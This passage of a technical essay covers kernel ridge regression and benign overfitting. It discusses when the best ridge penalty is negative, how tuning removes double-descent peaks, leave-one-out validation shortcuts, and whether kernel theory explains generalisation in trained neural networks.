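| 1 | 9 | 9.1 | 1.119 | 1.099 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| 0.0114 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.0129 | 0.0129 |
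| 0.001 | −1.0 | −0.46 | 0.00125 | 0.00118 |

The rule gives too small a ridge because it leaves out the noise that reaches predictions through the small modes, and a larger ridge reduces that noise too.

Interpolation raises the error by at most 6% in this table, because the target lies in the large modes and the many small ones spread the noise thinly. Since E_0 is 1.12, no positive ridge can lower the error by more than 11%, but this limit doesn't apply to negative ridges. With no noise, a ridge of about −0.8 would cut the error by a factor of 30, though only from 0.00013 to 0.000004.

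A negative ridge matters more when the hidden ridge is far too large. In the earlier variant of this kernel with small eigenvalues of 0.01, a ridge of −69 lowers the interpolator's test error from 0.53 to 0.36. The original kernel reaches 0.28 without any ridge, so changing the kernel is the better remedy. The ridge δ must also keep all eigenvalues of K + δI positive, so it must stay above −λ_min(K), which is about −82 here, where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K.

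### What decides the sign

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, give a general condition for a negative best ridge when there are more features than samples. Written with learnabilities, it is

Σ L_i(1 − L_i)² v_i² / (Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²) > Σ L_i²(1 − L_i) / Σ L_i(1 − L_i),

and it must hold at every κ above the ridgeless one. Both sides are averages of the learnability. The left side averages over the error that remains, with noise counted as a mode of learnability 0. The right side averages over the modes in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i), which is how a new sample's unit of learnability divides among them.

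Noise moves the left side towards 0, so with enough noise the best ridge is always positive. If all eigenvalues are equal, every L_i is the same and the left side can't exceed the right, so the best ridge is never negative.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, had already worked out the noise-free case. If the target has larger weights on the features with larger variance, the best ridge is negative. If it has smaller weights on those features, the best ridge is positive even without noise, because the interpolator uses too much of its capacity on the wrong directions. They also prove that the best ridge is never negative when there are fewer features than samples, because there is then no hidden ridge to cancel.

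Suppose there are twice as many features as samples, a quarter of the features have variance 5 and squared weights averaging 5, and the rest have variance 1 and squared weights averaging 1. Under Wu and Xu's sufficient condition, the best ridge is negative when the noise variance is below about 1% of the signal variance. The risk formula shows that the sign actually changes near 2%.

### Genes, digits and hidden variables

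The best-known evidence from real data is in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020). Its main data set has the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats, together with ten blood-chemistry measurements to predict. In ten-fold cross-validation with 50 randomly chosen genes, the best ridge was above 0, and smaller ridges did much worse. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest ridge tested was the best for five of the ten measurements. For four others the best ridge was larger, but a ridge near 0 did almost as well.

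They reproduced this in a simulation with 64 samples, in which all the features were weakly correlated and contributed equally to the label. The target then lies along the direction of largest variance. The best ridge became negative at about 600 features and reached −150 at 1,000. The risk formula gives nearly the same numbers, with a change of sign near 570 features and a best ridge of about −153 at 1,000. According to the formula, that ridge lowers the test error only slightly, from 1.257 to 1.243 in units of the noise variance.

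In another simulation, Kobak and colleagues started with 50 features, for which the best ridge was 31, and added purely random features of variance 1. As they added features, the ridgeless error rose to the usual peak, fell to a minimum and rose again. With fewer random features than at the minimum, some extra ridge helped. Near the minimum the best ridge was 0, and beyond it the best ridge was negative.

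Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, with 64 training images and 2,000 random features. The best ridge was about −80, but only after 20 of the 100 training sets were excluded because the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix was below 100. In those sets, the error rose sharply when the ridge came close to cancelling that eigenvalue. A negative ridge chosen for its average performance can therefore give a large error on a particular data set.

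In the latent-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, each of p features is a noisy measurement of d hidden variables, and the labels depend on the hidden variables. The best ridge tends to 0 as p grows, even with some label noise. Let Z be the matrix of hidden variables. With many features, the kernel matrix is approximately (p/d)ZZᵀ + pI, which is proportional to ZZᵀ + dI, so the measurement noise acts as a ridge of d on the hidden variables. The best ridge on those variables is dσ²/r², where σ² is the variance of the label noise and r² is the signal strength. Whenever the label noise is weaker than the signal, the ridge from measurement noise is already too large, and adding a positive ridge increases the error. Hastie and colleagues consider only ridges of 0 and above, so their best value tends to 0 instead of becoming negative.

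The more recent *A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) recommends "negative regularization" for small data sets, which mostly means reducing a positive starting ridge. In one simulation, the best adjustment to a ridge of 0.2 was −0.196, which leaves 0.004. In tests on the input distributions of real data sets with simulated labels, allowing such adjustments lowered the root-mean-square error by 7% to 50% compared with a method that could only keep or raise the starting ridge. These gains show that a ridge can be much too large, but they don't show that it should be below 0.

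In the one experiment where the ridge itself took negative values, a positive ridge gave the lowest test error. The model had 12 features, and the lowest possible ridge was −0.021. The test error was 0.148 with a ridge of 0.05, 0.150 with no ridge, 0.152 with a ridge of −0.005 and 0.477 with a ridge of −0.018.

### The peak disappears

A well-tuned ridge removes the double-descent peak. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for Gaussian features of equal variance, for every target and every finite sample size. With the best ridge, the expected test error is the average over data matrices of

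σ² + σ² Σ_i 1/(s_i² + dσ²/r²),

where the s_i are the singular values of the data matrix, with zeros for directions that the data don't reach. Adding a sample never lowers any singular value, so no term in the sum can grow. Without a ridge, a new singular value close to zero adds an enormous 1/s_i². With the ridge, such a direction contributes about r²/d, as it did before the new sample arrived.

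In the earlier example with 1,000 features in which more data hurt, the best ridge is 10 at every sample size.

| Samples | Excess error, no ridge | Excess error, ridge of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,053 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The ridge makes almost no difference at 500 samples and cuts the error tenfold at 990. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a ridge larger than the best one leaves no peak, so near the threshold a ridge that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

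They prove a similar result for growing models, in which each model sees a random projection of the inputs. In experiments with unequal variances, the test error of ridgeless regression on 30 features peaked near 15 and 30 samples. Tuning the ridge removed both peaks, although the best value changed with the sample size. Patil and colleagues prove, for n and p growing in proportion, that the tuned error improves with more data even when negative ridges are allowed and the test data follow a different distribution from the training data.

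Tuning the ridge penalty also changes the best model size. For models that lack some relevant features, Hastie and colleagues find that the error with a tuned penalty is lowest when there are about as many features as samples, where the ridgeless error is highest.

The guarantee fails if the noise differs between inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a problem with two possible inputs at right angles to each other. The first appears 98% of the time and always has the label 1, while the second has the label 20 or −20 at random. With the best ridge for each sample size, the error is below 8.157 with one sample but above 8.179 with two. When the sample contains both inputs, the best ridge would be zero for the first and very large for the second, but the same ridge must be used for both.

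### Leave-one-out error without refitting

In practice nobody knows κ*, and users choose the ridge by validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one sample, and measures the error on the sample it left out. For an interpolator, one matrix inverse gives all n leave-one-out errors:

y_i − f₋ᵢ(x_i) = [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii,

where f₋ᵢ is the interpolator fitted without sample i. Hastie and colleagues derive this as the limit of the usual ridge formula.

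There is also a direct argument. If we replace the label y_i with the prediction f₋ᵢ(x_i), the interpolator of the new labels is f₋ᵢ, since it already passes through the new point. This function has no kernel term centred at x_i, so the i-th entry of K⁻¹ times the new labels is 0. The replacement lowered the i-th label by the leave-one-out error, so [K⁻¹y]_i minus [K⁻¹]_ii times that error is 0.

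For example, take two samples with similarity 0.5 and labels 1 and 1:

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], K⁻¹ = [[4/3, −2/3], [−2/3, 4/3]], K⁻¹y = (2/3, 2/3).

Each leave-one-out error is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. Fitting only the second sample gives the same error at the first input, where the interpolator predicts 0.5 and the label is 1.

With a ridge, K + δI replaces K. Generalised cross-validation replaces each diagonal entry of the inverse with their average, which gives the trace formula that Jacot and colleagues used to estimate test error. Here the diagonal entries are equal, so both methods give a mean squared error of 0.25. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for features of equal variance and a target with no preferred direction, choosing a positive ridge by either method does as well in the limit as using the best ridge.

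### When validation misleads

Leave-one-out errors can be far too small when samples are correlated. Suppose two readings come from the same animal, have similarity 0.99 and contain the same measurement error, so that both labels are 1 when the truth is 0. Leaving out one reading gives an error of 0.01, because the other reading has the same mistake. The remedy is to leave out everything from one animal at once. For a group B of samples, the errors are

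([K⁻¹]_BB)⁻¹ [K⁻¹y]_B,

by the same argument as for one sample. If no other animals are similar, both errors are now 1. For time series, the groups are blocks of neighbouring times.

*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* shows that generalised cross-validation gives wrong estimates for correlated data. It also derives a corrected version, which requires knowing the correlations and assumes that the noise is correlated in the same way as the inputs.

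Designed samples usually cause the opposite error. If the labelled points are evenly spaced on a line, a held-out point sits in the middle of a gap two spacings wide, while a new input falls in a gap one spacing wide. For the Laplace kernel with closely spaced points, the squared uncertainty P² at a held-out point is three times its average over new inputs, so validation makes the model look worse than it is.

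A design may also label unusual inputs too often. In the earlier pool, 1% of the inputs were outliers. Suppose a design spends half its labels on outliers, and the squared leave-one-out errors average 1 on the outliers and 0.2 on the rest. The plain average is 0.6, but weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool gives 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.21. To correct for this, the analyst can weight each error by how common its input is among future inputs, divided by how likely the design was to choose it. This works for independent draws with known probabilities, as in leverage-score sampling. Greedy selection has no such probabilities, so the analyst has to rely on the random check labels described earlier.

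The best ridge can also change when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Patil and colleagues trained on all ten handwritten digits and then removed some digits from the test images. The best ridge per sample was 1.03 with every digit, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Validation on the training data would have chosen a value near 1.03 each time. However, they prove that the best ridge is the same for every test distribution if the target has no preferred direction.

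### A short procedure

1. Inspect the spectrum. Compute the eigenvalues of K. If the smallest ones cluster around a value well above 0, that value is roughly the hidden ridge. If they run down to 0, there is hardly any.
2. Estimate the noise. Label a few inputs twice, independently. Half the average squared difference between the two labels estimates σ².
3. Compute κ ≈ 1/trace(K⁻¹) and E_0 ≈ n · trace(K⁻²)/(trace K⁻¹)². The second formula holds because E_0 is n times the rate at which κ grows with δ.
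4. Validate at several ridges, including 0. Leave out whole groups if samples are related, and weight the errors if a design chose the inputs.
5. Decide. If E_0 is close to 1, a ridge of 0 is fine. If the validated error is still far above σ², the kernel or the number of labels is at fault. If E_0 is large and the labels are noisy, use the ridge with the lowest validated error, or tune the subset size instead. Try a negative ridge only if the validated error is still falling as δ reaches 0, and keep it well above minus the smallest eigenvalue of K.

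## Does the explanation carry over to neural networks?

The explanation carries over to extremely wide networks, because training one by gradient descent amounts to ridgeless regression with a fixed kernel. In networks of practical size, the kernel changes during training. The theory can still describe regression on the features such a network learns, but it does not predict those features.

### A very wide network has a fixed kernel

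Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w, and let w0 be its random starting weights. If training moves the weights only a little, the output is nearly linear in the change:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w0) + g(x)·(w − w0),

where g(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. This is linear regression on the features g(x). The corresponding kernel, k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. As the layers get wider, this kernel approaches a fixed limit and stops changing during training.

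Gradient descent on the squared error then finds the exact fit closest to the starting weights. Averaged over random starts, that fit is the ridgeless solution for the tangent kernel. A single network also keeps part of its random starting function, just as the two-weight example ended at a different exact fit when it started at (1, 0).

A linear network with one hidden layer shows why width matters. Let

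f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j (b_j·x),

where each of the m hidden units has an output weight a_j and a list of input weights b_j. Its tangent kernel is A(x·x′) + xᵀBx′, where A is the average of a_j² and B is the average of the matrices b_j b_jᵀ. Suppose that A = 1, B is the identity and the output is 0 at the start. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, every direction then has a kernel eigenvalue of 2. Now let the target be 10(u·x) for a vector u of length 1, and let the network see plenty of data. Gradient descent with tiny steps raises the eigenvalue along u to √(4 + 400/m), and the others by half as much.

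| Hidden units m | Eigenvalue along u | Eigenvalue in other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.47 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 2.41 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0001 | 2.00005 |

With a million hidden units, each output weight moves by only about 0.005. Together these changes produce the whole target, and the kernel stays the same.

### Practical networks learn the spectrum too

The narrow networks in the table learn features. Training raises the eigenvalue most in the direction the labels depend on, so the kernel matches the target better as the network learns. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, explains a non-linear example by Rubin and collaborators, a Bayesian network with two trainable layers whose target depends on one direction. The hidden weights start with the same variance in every direction, and learning adds variance along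 the useful one, as it does for B above. In that model the change is sudden, and Rubin and collaborators connect it to a jump in test performance.

The risk formula assumes that the kernel is fixed independently of the labels, but feature learning violates this assumption. If noisy labels shape the kernel, some of the noise can affect its eigenvalues. The formula therefore cannot predict a practical network's error from the network's initial kernel.

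### What happened when networks fitted noisy labels

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues tested trained networks as well as kernels. They randomly flipped a share of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained a Wide ResNet, a large image network, until it fitted every label. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and it levelled off above the best possible value as the training set grew. This is tempered overfitting, which in classification means an error between the best possible and that of random guessing.

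A second experiment trained an ordinary fully connected network on two classes of MNIST digits. After a single pass through the data, the network overfitted benignly in the paper's sense, although it did not interpolate. When trained to an exact fit, the same network showed tempered overfitting. Stopping early, which acts as a regulariser, therefore prevented the harm from fitting the data exactly.

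Their kernel theory gives the same result for the tangent kernels of networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with 0. For any fixed dimension d, these kernels are tempered, with an excess error roughly proportional to 1/d. This agreement is consistent with the kernel explanation, but it doesn't show that the trained networks behaved as fixed kernels.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

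Some exact fitting is useful. A language learner needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and must also remember that "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Physical Review X, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study a problem in which a learner must do both.

The inputs are n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. A share 1 − ε of them, called the rules, are labelled 1 or −1 depending on which side of a hidden plane they lie. The rest, called the facts, have random labels, and the learner isn't told which inputs are which. For the learner this is the same as ordinary label noise, but the scoring counts errors in recalling the facts as well as errors on new inputs labelled by the rule.

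When n is proportional to d, the kernel matters only through the two numbers from Liang and Rakhlin's theorem: the slope h′(0), which governs the linear part of the fit, and the curvature q, which acts as a hidden ridge. Farné and colleagues use the replica method to show that, for squared error, the best explicit ridge is

δ = h′(0)·(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − q,

or 0 if this is negative.

The rule dσ²/r² from the previous section gives the same result. The best linear approximation to the labels has variance r² = 2(1 − ε)²/π. The remaining variance, 1 − r², acts as noise because a linear function cannot fit the random labels or the sharp step at the plane. The ratio (1 − r²)/r² is the bracket in the formula. With 10% random labels, this ratio is 0.94, so a kernel with q = 0.94h′(0) needs no added ridge.

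The next table shows the results of their formulas for ε = 0.1 and n = 2.22d. The error-function and ReLU kernels correspond to very wide networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and the Gaussian kernel uses the best bandwidth for the task.

| Kernel | q/h′(0) | Rule error, no ridge | Rule error, best ridge | Facts wrong, no ridge | Facts wrong, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
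| Linear | 0 | 22.9% | 20.8% | 20% | 24% |
| Error function | 0.09 | 22.1% | 20.8% | 0% | 17% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 21.2% | 20.8% | 0% | 1% |
| Gaussian, tuned | 0.94 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 0% | 0% |

All four kernels learn the rule equally well with a tuned ridge, but only the last also recalls every fact. Spare capacity makes exact recall possible, and the kernel's curvature determines how much that recall worsens learning of the rule. Choosing the right curvature requires knowing ε, just as choosing a ridge does.

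No method could have an error below 20.1% here, so the kernels are close to the best. They fall behind with more data, because their error shrinks only as √(d/n), while the best possible error shrinks as d/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples instead of twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyses kernel ridge regression on a related task, where the learner must work out an order and remember an exception to it.

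Farné and colleagues then tested learned features on CIFAR-10. Cats had the label 1 and dogs −1, while 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were automobiles with random labels. They trained each network without a ridge, froze its features and refitted only the last layer at a range of ridges. With random features, the ridge that was best for classifying cats and dogs made the model lose many of the automobiles' labels. Features learned by a two-layer network improved both classification and recall of those labels, though there was still a trade-off between the two. With a four-layer network, the fit with the lowest test error still reproduced every automobile's label.

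This looks more favourable than the tempered results of 2022, but the test was easier in one respect. The random labels were all on automobiles, and the test images were all cats and dogs. A network that can tell cars from animals can fit the random labels without affecting its predictions on the test images. In the earlier experiment, the flipped labels were on the same kinds of image as the test set. Farné and colleagues also say that their experiment doesn't explain how training builds such features, or show that depth alone is responsible.

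### Would any interpolator do?

The preference for a small norm would explain little if almost every exact fit predicted well. In the running example with ten large modes, 10,000 small ones and 100 samples, if gradient descent starts from random weights with variance s² instead of from zero, it keeps the part of those weights that the data don't determine. This adds s² times the average of P², or 1.10s², to the test error. If the random weights are about as large as the true ones (s² = 0.1), the test error rises from 0.28 to 0.39.

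Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, answer the question for linear classifiers. They find that, if n/d is small enough, all but an exponentially small fraction of the weight vectors of a given length that classify every training point correctly have nearly the same test error. In their numerical comparison, gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, had lower test error than this typical value over a wide range of settings, and so did a simple linear programme.

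For example, take 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions from two Gaussian classes whose centres are four standard deviations apart. Their equations give an error of about 40% for the typical interpolating classifier. The minimum-norm fit to the labels has an error of about 16%, and the lowest possible error for any classifier is 2.3%. So good interpolators exist, but one chosen at random would almost never be among them.

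Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney concluded in 2021 that good classifiers are abundant among interpolators. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption in the earlier analysis that can hold only if the distance between the class centres grows with the dimension. When the classes are that far apart, the typical interpolator is good too.

Even without noise, the minimum-norm fit can still be far from the best use of the data. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study inputs with one strong coordinate of variance γ and d weak ones of variance 1, and a label that depends only on the strong one. Take γ = 100, d = 1,000 and a single training input with squared length 1,100 and label 1. The minimum-norm fit recovers only 9% of the signal, because the weak coordinates act as an implicit ridge penalty of 1,000. Its test error is 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting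 0.

The best multiple of x has a test error of 0.09, but it predicts 10 at the training input, where the label is 1. It is equivalent to using a ridge of −990, which cancels nearly all of the hidden ridge. With more samples, the best combination of the training inputs starts to predict well once n is much larger than d/γ², while the interpolator needs n to be much larger than d/γ. Ranade and Sahai show that one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, comes close to the best combination if the step size is large. So gradient descent doesn't always favour interpolation, and interpolation isn't always desirable.

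### What would count as an explanation?

Classical theory explains good prediction by proving that the gap between training error and test error is small. An interpolator of noisy labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of at least σ², so its gap is at least σ² however many samples there are. No theorem can therefore show that the gap vanishes, even for an interpolator whose test error is close to σ².

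One defence of the classical argument from limited capacity, which theorists call uniform convergence, was that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a large network can express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang and colleagues undermined this defence in 2017 by replacing all the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, so the functions that training can reach are not a simple class. When trained on the true labels, the networks also predicted nearly as well without the usual regularisers.

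Algorithmic stability, another classical approach, bounds the gap by how much the predictor changes when one training example changes. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tracks this change through training. If each step multiplies the existing change by at most a and adds at most b, the final change bounds the gap. But Katende also sketches a proof that, for some benignly overfitting interpolators, no such bound can be small.

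The reason is that if one label changes by 1, an interpolator's prediction at that input must also change by 1, whatever the sample size. Katende's measure is based on the worst-case input, so it includes the full change. In the running example, the same change moves the prediction at a typical new input by only about 0.03. An explanation of benign overfitting therefore has to take into account where new inputs fall, as the effective ranks do.

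Many researchers instead explain generalisation by a preference for simple functions. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin argues that an interpolating method should choose the smoothest function that fits the data, and calls this a pure form of Occam's razor. A larger function space contains every fit in a smaller one, so its smoothest fit is at least as smooth, which would explain the second descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is enough to reproduce benign overfitting. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, argues that repeatedly applying logical operations in a fully connected architecture produces an exponential bias towards simple functions.

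Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of generalisation now appeal to "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem. The classical theorems concern whole classes of functions and need no assumption that simple functions are more often true, but a preference for simpler individual functions does need that assumption. Such a preference also depends on the language used to describe the functions. For instance, the functions sin(αx) have a single parameter α, yet as a class they have infinite capacity. Kernel norms have the same weakness, since adding spikes to the Laplace kernel changed the norms but not the set of functions.

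The best counterargument is that theorems for kernel regression connect a small norm of the target to good predictions. Epperly's error bound covers noiseless labels, and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers noisy ones.

This reply answers the claim that nothing connects the norm to prediction, but the connection depends on the task. Classical theory also needs a suitable class, one that contains a good predictor. If a class of limited capacity is unsuitable, the training error is high, whereas an interpolator's training error is 0 even when the kernel is wrong. One can detect a wrong kernel from leave-one-out errors instead. The norm is therefore a sound explanation for kernels, under a checkable condition. For a network that learns its features, training determines the relevant norm, so the same theorem can't explain in advance why the network will predict well.

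Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several candidates for the missing assumption. One is that the world is simple, which they find too general to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The most concrete proposals concern particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have statistical regularities, including power laws, that deep networks are well suited to exploit. In the same year, Teney and colleagues argued that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

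A preference for simple rules can also make a learner miss real structure. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Summerfield, 2026), both people and networks tended to settle on rules too simple for the data. Training that moved from simple tasks to complex ones helped both abandon those rules.
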